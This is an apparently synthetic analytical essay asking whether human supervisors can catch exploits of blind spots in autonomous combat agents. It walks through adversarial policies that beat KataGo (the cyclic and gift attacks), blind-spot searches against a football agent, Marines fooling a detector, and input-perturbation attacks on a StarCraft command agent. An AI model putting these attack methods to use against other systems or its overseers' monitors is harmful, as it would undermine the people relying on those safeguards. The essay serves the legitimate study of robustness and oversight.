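# Human oversight as a hedge against exploitable blind spots in autonomous combat agents

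## What would a human supervisor be asked to do?

Human oversight of autonomous weapons means that a person approves what a machine does in combat, or watches it and can stop it. Governments, campaigners and soldiers favour oversight for several reasons, one of them practical. Software that fights well on average may still have a weakness that an enemy can learn to trigger at will. A person who noticed the software going wrong could take over the decision before the enemy gained an advantage, so oversight would be a hedge against weaknesses that the designers did not find in testing.

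An autonomous combat agent is software that chooses manoeuvres, targets or fire for a weapon or a force without a human making each choice. In August 2020, at the AlphaDogfight Trials held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one such agent built by the company Heron Systems fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The agent won 5–0, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, and Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here’s who won*, put all five wins at under two minutes. The agent obeyed the aircraft's physical limits but not Air Force training rules, such as the one against passing within 500 feet of another aircraft. The pilot never hit it, though he lasted longer each round as he tried to learn how it flew. Five rounds are too few to conclude much from that, but an enemy in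 a long war would have many more chances to learn.

DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced the first such fights in the air, in which AI agents in 2023 flew a modified F-16, the X-62A VISTA, against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a speed at which an aircraft covers that distance in little more than a second. Safety pilots in the X-62A had a switch that disengaged the AI, but they never had to use it during the dogfights. Kohler's account doesn't suggest that the opposing pilots were looking for weaknesses in the software, so the unused switch is evidence about how safely the AI flew, but hardly any evidence about whether an opponent could exploit it.

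Autonomous combat agents now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 agents flew the X-62A through 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, using data from a real infrared sensor. That July, DARPA (2026) described tests with converted fleet F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, in which a pilot in the cockpit monitors the agent and can retake control by flipping a switch. The agency expects the work to lead to human pilots commanding teams of uncrewed aircraft. A supervisor would then have to watch several aircraft without being aboard any of them.

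### Blind spots, exploits and overrides

A blind spot is a situation in which an otherwise strong agent reliably makes serious mistakes. It need not look difficult to a person. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) described image-recognition software that generally identified objects about as well as people do. But it also labeled some images as animals, with more than 99.6 percent confidence, where people see only static or wavy lines. Scharre wrote that some mistakes are inevitable, but that these were a problem because they were alien to people, who therefore could not easily predict them.

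An exploit is behaviour by an opponent that steers the agent into a blind spot. For example, an agent might dive after any opponent that seems to be losing speed, because doing so nearly always won in training. An enemy pilot who knew this could fake the loss of speed and lead the agent within range of a second fighter's guns. Scharre calls this "behavioral hacking", as distinct from ordinary hacking, which breaks into a computer, and spoofing, which sends false data. An enemy could look for such tricks by hand or train a program to find them. Researchers have beaten superhuman Go programs with adversarial policies, which are strategies trained to exploit one particular agent's mistakes rather than to play or fight well in general.

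A supervisor overrides the agent by stopping it or taking the decision from it. If the agent was acting correctly at the time, this is a false override. The supervisor has to act within the intervention window, which runs from the first sign of the exploit that the supervisor can see to the moment when nothing can prevent the loss. In the imagined dive, the window might open when the second fighter appears on a display, and it closes when the agent is too low and too close to get away.

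### In, on and out of the loop

The supervisor's role is usually described in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) explained the terms by the relation between the machine and its human controller, regardless of how intelligent the machine is. The simplest way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

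A system with a human in the loop stops and waits until a person approves the action. Scharre's example is C-RAM, an American system that protects bases from rockets, artillery and mortar rounds. Its radars track the incoming round and its software marks off a zone around friendly aircraft, but the gun does not fire until an operator verifies the target and presses a button.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. When Scharre and Horowitz counted, at least 30 countries had defensive systems with such a mode, for attacks that leave a person too little time to respond. With a human out of the loop, a person cannot intervene while the system is operating, even if they are watching.

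A supervisor in the loop who fails to respond therefore leaves the agent idle while the enemy keeps moving, whereas one on the loop lets an exploit run to its end. A supervisor in the loop who approves everything out of habit offers no more protection than one who is asleep on the loop. For this reason, Scharre requires that the operator have enough information to make an informed decision, so that approval is not a formality.

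The labels also depend on which decision one has in mind. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer who argues for dropping the vocabulary altogether, gives the example of adaptive cruise control. A driver who steers and sets the system is in the loop for driving the car, but on the loop for keeping its distance from the car ahead. Classification is also disputed for uncrewed aircraft that follow a human pilot's "play-calling". Some would put that pilot on the loop, while Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a person who only gives the initial order as out of it. DiNapoli also objects that the loop sets no standard for the quality of the person's involvement. This objection is fair and more serious for the hedge, since a supervisor in any of these positions can be badly informed.

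Official language does not settle what a human supervisor would be asked to do. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, though officials and commentators often say it does.

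### Five steps that must all succeed

Putting a person in or on the loop does not by itself defeat an exploit. For the hedge to work, five things have to go right before the intervention window closes:

1. A sign of the exploit is visible to the supervisor. In the imagined dive, a feigned loss of speed may look exactly like a real one, and the second fighter may be out of sensor range.
2. The supervisor reads the sign as exploitation, and not as bad luck or as an odd but sound manoeuvre. Heron's agent broke rules that pilots learn in training, and it won, so strangeness alone proves little.
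3. The supervisor decides to override, against an agent that is usually right.
4. The command gets through. A pilot in the cockpit has a switch, but a supervisor elsewhere depends on a radio link that the enemy will try to jam, and on software that still responds.
5. The supervisor has a better action to substitute.

Scharre attributes the delay between failure and correction to much the same causes: slow communications and the time a person needs to understand that the system is performing badly and work out what to do.

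Because every step must succeed, the overall odds can be poor even when the odds at each step are good. If each of the five steps succeeded 90 percent of the time, given that the earlier ones had, the whole process would succeed about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). At 80 percent per step, the figure is 33 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and in a real fight the odds would vary a great deal between steps.

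Scharre retells an episode from the air war over Kosovo that includes all five steps. On 17 April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at the reported position of a Serbian radar. The weapons officer steered it remotely through a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left the officer announced that he was ditching the weapon and steered it into an empty field. So nine seconds can be enough, but nobody had built the scene to deceive him, a steeple is easy to recognise, and the alternative was obvious and harmless. A supervisor who switches off an agent in the middle of a dogfight has no such alternative, because somebody or something must go on flying the aircraft with an enemy close by.

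Air France Flight 447 shows how human intervention can fail even when people notice the first sign of trouble and have full control. In June 2009 the airliner's speed indicators froze over the Atlantic and the autopilot disengaged. By Scharre's account, the pilots correctly identified the loss of the speed readings within eleven seconds, while the aircraft was still flying normally. They then misread what the aircraft was doing and made a series of errors that were worse than doing nothing. Their errors stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

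### The practical argument and the moral one

Much of the public debate about autonomous weapons concerns law and morality rather than winning. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur, held that a human being should decide afresh on each use of force, even if a machine would be more accurate. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty against weapons that do not allow "meaningful human control". Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, sets out these arguments to attack them. Scharre distinguishes the human as moral agent, who judges whether force is right, from the human as fail-safe, who steps in when the weapon goes wrong. The fail-safe argument depends entirely on whether supervisors save aircraft, whereas Heyns's argument would hold even if they never did.

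### The case for the hedge, and the case against

Defense One's April 2015 essay *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* warned that a weapon with no human in the loop could, if it malfunctioned or an enemy hacked it, keep engaging targets until it ran out of ammunition or was destroyed. As a fail-safe, the essay proposed "human circuit breakers", modeled on those that halt stock trading when prices plunge. Regulators introduced the stock market breakers after automated trading helped knock nearly 10 percent off the Dow Jones within minutes in 2010. The essay also called for "human firewalls" against hacking and spoofing.

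Scharre's 2016 report centers its account of risk on damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it. This grows with the danger of the task, the speed of engagements, the ammunition on board, the weapon's reach and the delay before correction. Identical weapons also run the same software, so a trick that works on one will probably work on all of them. Requiring a person to approve each engagement keeps one failure from repeating until the weapon runs out of ammunition or spreading across the fleet. People can also draw on context that the machine lacks. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a computer's report of five American missiles because a first strike with only five made no sense to him.

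Scharre does not promise that a human supervisor will prevent the first failure. Humans were in the loop when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and he credits them only with preventing more shootdowns. Supporters of a ban raise the same concern. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* gives militaries themselves a reason to keep a human fail-safe, because weapons could kill friendly forces faster than humans can intervene.

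This reasoning fits some failures better than others. If a weapon is shooting at the wrong targets, stopping it solves most of the problem. But if an enemy has lured an agent into a losing position, the agent also has to get out of it, and stopping the agent may only help the enemy destroy it. A force with many copies of the agent could still benefit from holding back the rest after losing one aircraft.

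Sceptics object that fights are too fast for a human to supervise. DiNapoli quotes Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. Sceptics also object that exploits are too subtle for a supervisor to catch, and Scharre concedes that an operator may not learn of a failure until after it has occurred. Heller's evidence supports the sceptics too, although he writes about the law of war and not enemy trickery. He argues that critics of autonomous weapons assume soldiers perceive accurately and reason well, while real people do both badly in danger and uncertainty.

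The remaining objection is that people add nothing to a machine that is much better than they are, and may spoil its good decisions. Scharre wrote in 2016 that teams of humans and computers played better chess than either alone. But in a footnote drawing on the economist Tyler Cowen, he accepted the objection for fast games, in which a player has 30 to 60 seconds a move. He expected it to apply to slower games too as computers improved, until people added no value however much time they had.

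## What can people see in an exploited Go program that the program misses?

Machines are unusually easy to supervise in the board game Go. Both sides see the whole board, a human override always reaches the program, and minutes can pass between moves. If people could not notice an exploit in Go, they would have little hope of noticing one in a dogfight. Researchers have also found a blind spot in superhuman Go programs that an opponent can trigger in almost every game. They have published many of these games, so anyone can check what was visible and when.

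Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A group is dead if its owner can no longer prevent its capture, even while it is still on the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, and the margin does not matter.

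### A weak player that beats KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning, and the program then searches ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player without search, and Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best humans.

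KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo so that it could no longer learn, then trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against that copy. The adversary started from random play and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers switched to a later version of KataGo or allowed KataGo more search. They could give KataGo's network any position and read the output, but they could not see the network's weights. An enemy who captured a working drone might have similar access.

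The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked this with a rule about passing and trained a new adversary, which learned a different attack, now known as the cyclic attack. Training the new adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The new adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72 percent of 50 games. But it plays Go badly. One of the authors, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and ended up at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. The comparison is slightly unfair because the adversary still predicted people's moves as if they were KataGo's, but the authors doubt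 better predictions would have helped much.

The attack begins with a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties until it can capture the whole ring, which is large enough to decide the game. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs of this kind struggle to judge whether a ring-shaped group is safe. Such rings are normally very rare. Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game and changed the colour of a single stone to break the ring. A Go player would see almost no difference, because the same groups are alive and the best next moves are the same. But many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

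### One game from the supervisor's chair

Wang and colleagues published an expert's analysis of a typical win by the adversary, which played White. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. Suppose a supervisor with ordinary Go skill had watched this game and could have overridden any of KataGo's moves.

- Move 9: The adversary has opened with poor, non-standard moves, and KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90 percent. The supervisor sees a beginner losing.
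- Move 20: The adversary starts a small group in one quarter of the board that is dead by normal judgement. Elsewhere it plays close to the edge, which leaves the centre to KataGo. This still looks like bad play.
- Move 74: The adversary begins to use its "dead" stones for an encirclement. Over the next hundred moves or so, KataGo's stones in the top left loop around and connect to themselves, while white stones slowly close in on them.
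- Move 189: KataGo has its last chance to save the ring and plays elsewhere.
- Move 298: The game ends, after 109 moves in which KataGo had no way back.

According to the expert, the saving moves would have been trivial for any human who played at KataGo's usual level, and even someone who had played for only a few months might have found one.

If the intervention window opened at move 74, it stayed open for 115 moves, of which KataGo made 58. At ten seconds a move, those 115 moves would have taken about 19 minutes. Move 74 is a generous starting point, since the supervisor would have had to see a threat in a few stones that looked dead. A supervisor who became suspicious only when the white stones had closed most of the circle would have had less time, though speed would hardly have been the main difficulty.

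### Why the program's confidence gives no warning

A supervisor who stepped in only when KataGo's estimate of its chances fell would save a lot of effort but would act too late in these games. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically gave itself over a 99 percent chance of winning for most of the game, until the estimate suddenly collapsed, often just one move before the capture.

By the time KataGo's win estimate fell, the ring was usually past saving. Researchers examined 25 of the adversary's wins against KataGo at low search and 25 at 10 million visits to find the last move with which KataGo could still have won. On average, that move came 6.4 moves before the capture at low search and 8.4 moves before it at 10 million visits. An alarm tied to the win estimate would therefore usually go off too late for a supervisor to intervene. In some games the estimate swung wildly before it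 settled, which might have alerted someone. But displaying the estimate could also do harm. Someone worried about the ring might dismiss the concern on seeing that KataGo, a far stronger player, put its chance of winning at 99 percent.

More search helps only partly. Against an earlier version of the adversary, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten critical positions with half a million visits. Against the finished adversary, it chose a losing move in all five critical positions tested, even with a billion visits in each.

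The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly than KataGo's and were less confident, so a second program might give better warning than KataGo. However, the adversary learned about the rings by exploiting them, and defenders who had such a program would already have found the blind spot.

### Three defences and the attackers that beat them

KataGo's developers reacted quickly, and from December 2022 they started 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even with KataGo using only 32 visits per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it won 47 percent of 400 games with KataGo using 4,096 visits per move.

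Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed this up by testing three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on hand-picked positions. The second was a nine-round arms race. In each round, the program learned to beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker learned to beat the program. For the third, the researchers built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo and other leading programs used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods, and this seemed a plausible reason for misjudging a large ring.

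They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table gives their results, with the original attack in the first row for comparison.

| Defence | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute as share of program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
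| Hand-picked positions (December 2023) | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023) | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | Final attacker of the race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | New cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

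The compute shares include the training of the earlier attackers from which the new ones were developed. The share for the transformer program is therefore 467 percent, since that program had relatively little training itself. The extra training that enabled the old attacker to beat the transformer program took less computing than the program's own training. The 10 percent in the first row is lower than Wang and colleagues' 14 percent because Tseng and colleagues give a higher estimate of the computing used to train KataGo.

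The defences forced attackers to use more computing for each percentage point of success, and some attackers failed once the program searched more. The separately trained attacker that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. But even a 27 percent win rate is high, given that the best human players almost never beat programs of this strength.

The gift attack is the only one in the table that does not use a ring. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly plays two stones that the adversary can capture. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but Go's "superko" rule, which bans repeating an earlier board position, forbids the recapture here. This lets the adversary bring a dead group back to life.

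Known attacks are easy to defend against. When KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the new cyclic attack to the program's training, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91 percent to zero and the cyclic attack's from 65 to 3 percent. This is a reason to patch Go programs, and perhaps combat agents, after every known attack. But Tseng and colleagues then found the attack with the larger ring, which beat the patched program in more than half of its games.

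The cyclic attacks vary in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. These variations defeated networks trained on many examples of the attack, but Tseng and colleagues judge that they make little difference to a human defender. A supervisor who had learned to recognise the 2022 attack would probably have been ready for the cyclic attacks of 2024. This is the best argument Go provides for human oversight as a hedge. It does not extend to the gift attack, where knowing about rings would not have helped.

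### Networks since 2024

The win rates in the table belong to programs from 2022 to 2024. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In games started from 24 positions of the published attack, all with a ring already on the board, the original adversary succeeded 70 percent of the time against a plain convolutional network and 24 percent against the mixed one. This is a real improvement, but both networks were small, and the researchers did not train a new attacker against the mixed one. KataGo's training on hand-picked positions had also worked well until someone trained a new attacker against it.

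KataGo's May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list no new defence against cyclic attacks, and neither do the notes for the year before. They describe an experimental option from October 2025 that lets a person help. The user has to know where to look, but if they step through a line of play until KataGo finds a good move it had missed, the program is far more likely to find that move when they step back to the earlier position.

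In the summer of 2026 KataGo switched its strongest networks to transformers. AI Sensei, an online service for analysing Go games, describes them in its announcement *Transformers are here* as significantly stronger, with fewer misreads in complicated fights, but does not mention any test against trained attackers. Tseng and colleagues' transformer program lost to a trained attacker, although they left open whether a much deeper transformer would do better. Neither source reports a lasting defence, and how easily an attacker could beat the current networks remains an open question.

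### An observer who knows when to step in

Tseng and colleagues wanted a standard for a program that never fails where a person would succeed. They call a system human-robust in a given environment if even an all-knowing observer could not get a substantially better result by choosing when to hand some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The person has no hindsight and must do better consistently and on purpose. The "on purpose" condition excludes lucky habits. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, and may happen to remove stones that the adversary needs later.

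None of the Go programs that Tseng and colleagues tested met even the weakest version of this standard. They write that an amateur can make the right decisions against these attacks "virtually 100% of the time". Against the cyclic attacks in their examples, the amateur captures the adversary's group inside the ring, which has few liberties and no means of defence. Against the gift attack, the amateur doesn't offer the gift. They base this on the positions and give no count of amateurs who tried, but the answers are so simple that the claim is easy to believe.

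The claim is about someone with an important advantage: an observer has already chosen the moment for them. Tseng and colleagues explain why they included the observer. People who chose the moment themselves, without hindsight, would have to anticipate the program's failures or play better than it throughout. They consider such anticipation unrealistic in many cases, and nobody can outplay a superhuman program throughout. But people with hindsight would know too much about which move to make.

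This is a sensible compromise for measuring a program's weakness, but it leaves out the hardest part of judging a supervisor. The result establishes one of the five steps that an override requires, which is that the person has a better action to substitute. A sign of the exploit is also visible on an open board. But the supervisor still has to read that sign correctly and decide to overrule a much stronger player, and in the definition the observer does both.

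### Finding the moment without help

People can learn the pattern. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of both papers, studied the adversary's games and then carried out the cyclic attack without computer help. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, reports that Pelrine beat the strongest bot then available on the KGS server in 14 of 15 games. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a top human player beat practically anyone. A person who can carry out the attack can presumably recognise it when someone else does. But Pelrine had studied the attack beforehand, and the expert who judged KataGo's escape at move 189 trivial knew how that game had ended.

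Without such preparation, people did not find the blind spot. Many enthusiasts and professionals played against KataGo and used it for analysis after it appeared in 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these weaknesses until a program searched for them. This is only weak evidence against supervisors, because rings are so rare in normal play that KataGo's users had few chances to notice the problem, while a supervisor could see the ring on the board during an attack.

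The annotated games in *Positional adversarial training*, another page from the project, show the difficulty better. In one gift attack, KataGo's win estimate reached 98 percent by move 24, and little looked suspicious for more than a hundred moves. At move 206 KataGo first offered two stones, a harmless gift that it offered again several times. After move 263, the adversary had an eye at the top of the board, and another gift would bring a dead group back to life. KataGo made that gift at move 344 and still appeared to be ahead, until the same thing happened on the left side at move 366 and decided the game.

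A supervisor of this game would have had well over a hundred moves to think about a visible oddity. But after several harmless gifts, the supervisor would naturally have concluded that the oddity did not matter. To see why the later gift was different, the supervisor would have had to think of the superko rule and of a group that both players had long treated as dead. However, stopping the first gift would have had almost no downside, and a supervisor with a low tolerance for pointless moves might have saved the game without understanding the danger.

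In the game with the larger ring, a supervisor who had learned to watch for a finished ring would have acted too late. The adversary started to surround KataGo's stones in earnest around move 129. KataGo completed the ring at move 198, which made its loss inevitable, although the capture came only at move 233. The supervisor would have needed to recognise the ring while it was still open and stop KataGo from closing it.

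A supervisor may not always need to recognise the attack. During training, the adversary's results against one early KataGo network got worse while its results against later networks improved. The expert who examined the games thought the early network was no better at detecting the danger, but that it made many defensive moves when it was far ahead, as beginners do, and some of them happened to save its stones. A supervisor could deliberately do the same by insisting on safe moves whenever KataGo had a large lead.

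When a Go program is far ahead, a human could have it give up points for safety with little risk to the result. *Cyclic attack*, the project's page for the original adversary, shows ten sample games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. KataGo won two of them, by 155.5 and 231.5 points, so it could have given up many points in either and still won. Most such interventions would be false overrides, though, and making them routinely would do harm in close games or in any contest where an agent has to press its advantage quickly.

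Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues tested an unaided supervisor. A fair test would mix exploited games with ordinary ones without telling the supervisors which was which. Only some supervisors would know about the cyclic attack, and each could take over a limited number of moves. The test would also include an attack that none of them had seen, since defenders can train the program against attacks they know. To judge whether oversight is a useful hedge, researchers would compare the number of exploited games the supervisors rescued with the number of ordinary games they spoiled. The record of human-engine teams also provides evidence about the harm supervisors might do in ordinary games.

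## Do combat agents have weaknesses like those of Go programs?

The weakness behind the cyclic attack may not be peculiar to Go, because many combat agents learn much as KataGo did, by reinforcement learning, in which the agent fights many simulated battles and adjusts itself towards whatever earns a higher score. Such an agent gets little practice in situations that its training opponents never create, so combat agents very probably have blind spots too. It is much less certain that an enemy could exploit them in a real fight. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the outline of a programme to find weaknesses in the Pentagon's own AI systems, researchers have not demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and the risks remain largely unknown. Most of the evidence comes from simulators and games.

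### What the AlphaDogfight results measure

Heron's agent, Falco, was strong on average. At the AlphaDogfight Trials, it scored 213 kills against the other programs and lost its own aircraft 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Its 5–0 win over the F-16 pilot is a much smaller sample. A pilot who could win four fights in ten would still lose five in a row about 8 percent of the time, though this pilot never hit Falco.

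Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023) report in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* that Lockheed Martin's agent lost the final to Falco but also beat an F-16 pilot 5–0. They had tested it in 100 fights against each of three computer opponents: an earlier version of the agent and two simpler programs. It beat all three overall, but lost 15, 26 and 16 fights. Some fights started with the agent at a disadvantage, so not every loss reveals a mistake. Still, an agent that won every fight against a trained pilot lost almost one in five to weaker programs that nobody had trained to exploit it.

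The pilot who fought Falco had little chance to look for a blind spot. He had watched its earlier fights, but his own five took about ten minutes altogether, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI’s Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. His one advantage was that he could learn during the match, which the rules barred the agents from doing. In the fifth fight he took the combat down towards the minimum altitude. Falco's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, thought he was targeting an old weakness, because earlier versions had lost in almost half of defensive situations by dropping below that altitude. Heron had since fixed the problem, and the fix held in that fight, much as KataGo's patches held against the original attack. But one fight involving a weakness Heron already knew about provides hardly any evidence about weaknesses that nobody had found.

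A test like the one in Go would mean freezing a copy of Falco and training a program solely to beat it. Heron had tried to make Falco robust by training it against a league of 102 different agents, and Bell credited the league for Falco's ability to beat any opponent it met. But leagues may not be enough against a dedicated attacker. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in a two-player game, attackers trained against frozen agents succeeded about 94 percent of the time against league-trained agents and, depending on which side they played, 91 to 96 percent of the time against agents trained by a simpler method.

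Newer work on air combat also tends to measure average strength. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simulated F-16 agent that won 64 percent of its dogfights against its earlier version and lost 15 percent. This is good evidence that the extra training helped. But the earlier version had not trained against its successor, so the result is weak evidence of how the agent would fare against an opponent trained against it.

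### Losing positions in simulated football

A different approach is to search for situations where a strong agent plays badly. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, did this for TiZero, a program that controls a team in a realistic football video game. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and was the strongest program for the full eleven-a-side game.

The search starts from random positions of the players and the ball and shifts them slightly. A weaker program then plays against TiZero from each new position, and TiZero also plays against itself. If the weaker program does better against TiZero than TiZero does against itself, the position is a candidate blind spot. The search divides the pitch into 160 areas, keeps the worst position for TiZero in each, and then varies those positions further. Samvelyan used 51 comparison programs: 48 copies saved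 during TiZero's training and three simple bots that came with the game.

TiZero was better than all the other programs when play started from random positions. But in about 90 percent of the positions that the search produced, the weaker program did better, and it scored against TiZero about 70 percent of the time. Some of TiZero's mistakes would be obvious to anyone who knows football. It shot into its own goal, passed to teammates who were clearly offside, and in one case three of its defenders failed to stop an opponent running slowly past them. Other mistakes were more ordinary, such as shooting from a narrow angle when a better position was available.

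This is encouraging for human oversight in one respect, because it shows that a weaker player can have a better move to substitute in many situations, and not only in Go. However, Samvelyan's search could place every player anywhere on the field, whereas a real opponent would have to steer the game into one of these positions while TiZero resisted. The search therefore found many blind spots but did not show that anyone could exploit them.

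### The Marines and the cardboard box

Eight US Marines found and exploited a blind spot in a detection system without using a computer. Scharre describes the test in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it with an interview. DARPA was developing a robotic system to warn a squad of approaching people, and its engineers spent six days training it on Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to reach and touch it without being detected. It detected none of the eight, including two who somersaulted for 300 metres, two who hid under a cardboard box, and one who walked behind a stripped fir tree.

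According to Scharre, the system was fooled because it had learned to detect people walking and little else. He wrote that a human would easily have seen through the tricks (Business Insider, *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box*, 2023). This seems right, at least for an attentive person, and the incident is the clearest military example of people seeing what a machine misses.

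The Marines' test is weaker evidence about mature combat agents. DARPA told Business Insider that the system was an early prototype, and that in the next experiment its detection exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment. Scharre himself said that the test did not indicate what AI could do by 2023. KataGo failed in rare situations after an enormous amount of practice, whereas this detector failed on almost anything unlike the examples from its six days of training. More varied training would presumably stop boxes and somersaults from fooling it, but Marines would then look for other tricks.

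### False data in a command-and-control simulation

In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) attacked an agent that commands a whole force in the strategy game StarCraft II, which Army researchers had adapted to imitate real units and terrain. In one scenario, the agent's tanks, infantry and aircraft attack across a dry riverbed with only two crossing points. In the other, they defend Fort Irwin, an Army base in California. The agent receives a picture of the map and 287 numbers, such as the health and position of units. It sends each group of units towards one of nine areas of the map or keeps it in place.

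The attacker in this study intercepts the picture and the numbers sent to the agent and alters them slightly, without moving any troops. Because it has the agent's complete network, it can calculate which small alterations would most change the agent's orders.

The researchers ran 100 battles at each strength of disturbance. In most cases the agent's median score fell steeply even when no input value changed by more than 0.05 or 0.08, and stronger disturbances added less and less harm. In the riverbed scenario, the agent's aircraft were crucial for winning, but when its inputs were disturbed they finished with 2 percent of their health, while enemy aircraft kept 77 percent. Troops moved back and forth around a single spot, and aircraft strayed off course. At Fort Irwin, the agent's units withdrew to the bottom of the map when they should have attacked. The agent lost only slightly more units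 than usual because they mostly stayed out of the battle.

The attack was unreliable at low strength, and results varied widely between battles. It also largely failed against one agent, which the researchers had trained with a different algorithm for the riverbed scenario. That agent was a poor commander even without interference. When the researchers stopped the stronger agent's training early, it became hard to fool as well. The poorly trained agents seem to have resisted the attack because they gave nearly the same orders whatever data they received, which would also make them unfit for command.

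Dabholkar and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read and rewrite the agent's data and knew the whole network, and that the agent had no defences. Their results show how much damage an enemy could do with that access, but not how hard it would be to get. An enemy with such access would not have to interfere all the time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, attacked a simulated agent that steered a civil aircraft through traffic. By timing their attacks, they caused as many collisions as constant disturbance did while interfering only a quarter as often.

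### Behavioural and sensor-level exploits

In a behavioural exploit, the opponent acts in plain view, and the agent receives accurate data but draws the wrong conclusion. KataGo's input included every stone on the board, and the Marines' detector had a clear view of a box coming towards it. A sensor-level exploit targets the agent's sensors or data. The attacker may alter the data on its way to the agent, as Dabholkar and colleagues did, feed false signals to a sensor, or corrupt the examples from which the agent learns.

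A few exploits are hard to classify, such as the printed patterns that researchers have designed to make image-recognition software misread an object. People can see these patterns but find no meaning in them, so the patterns fit better with sensor-level exploits than with the cardboard box.

In a behavioural exploit, a supervisor can see the opponent's actions, even without grasping their purpose. In a sensor-level exploit, the supervisor's display may show the same false data that the agent receives. The supervisor would then need an independent source, or would have to infer the problem from signs in the agent's own conduct that people may or may not notice, such as troops moving back and forth for no reason.

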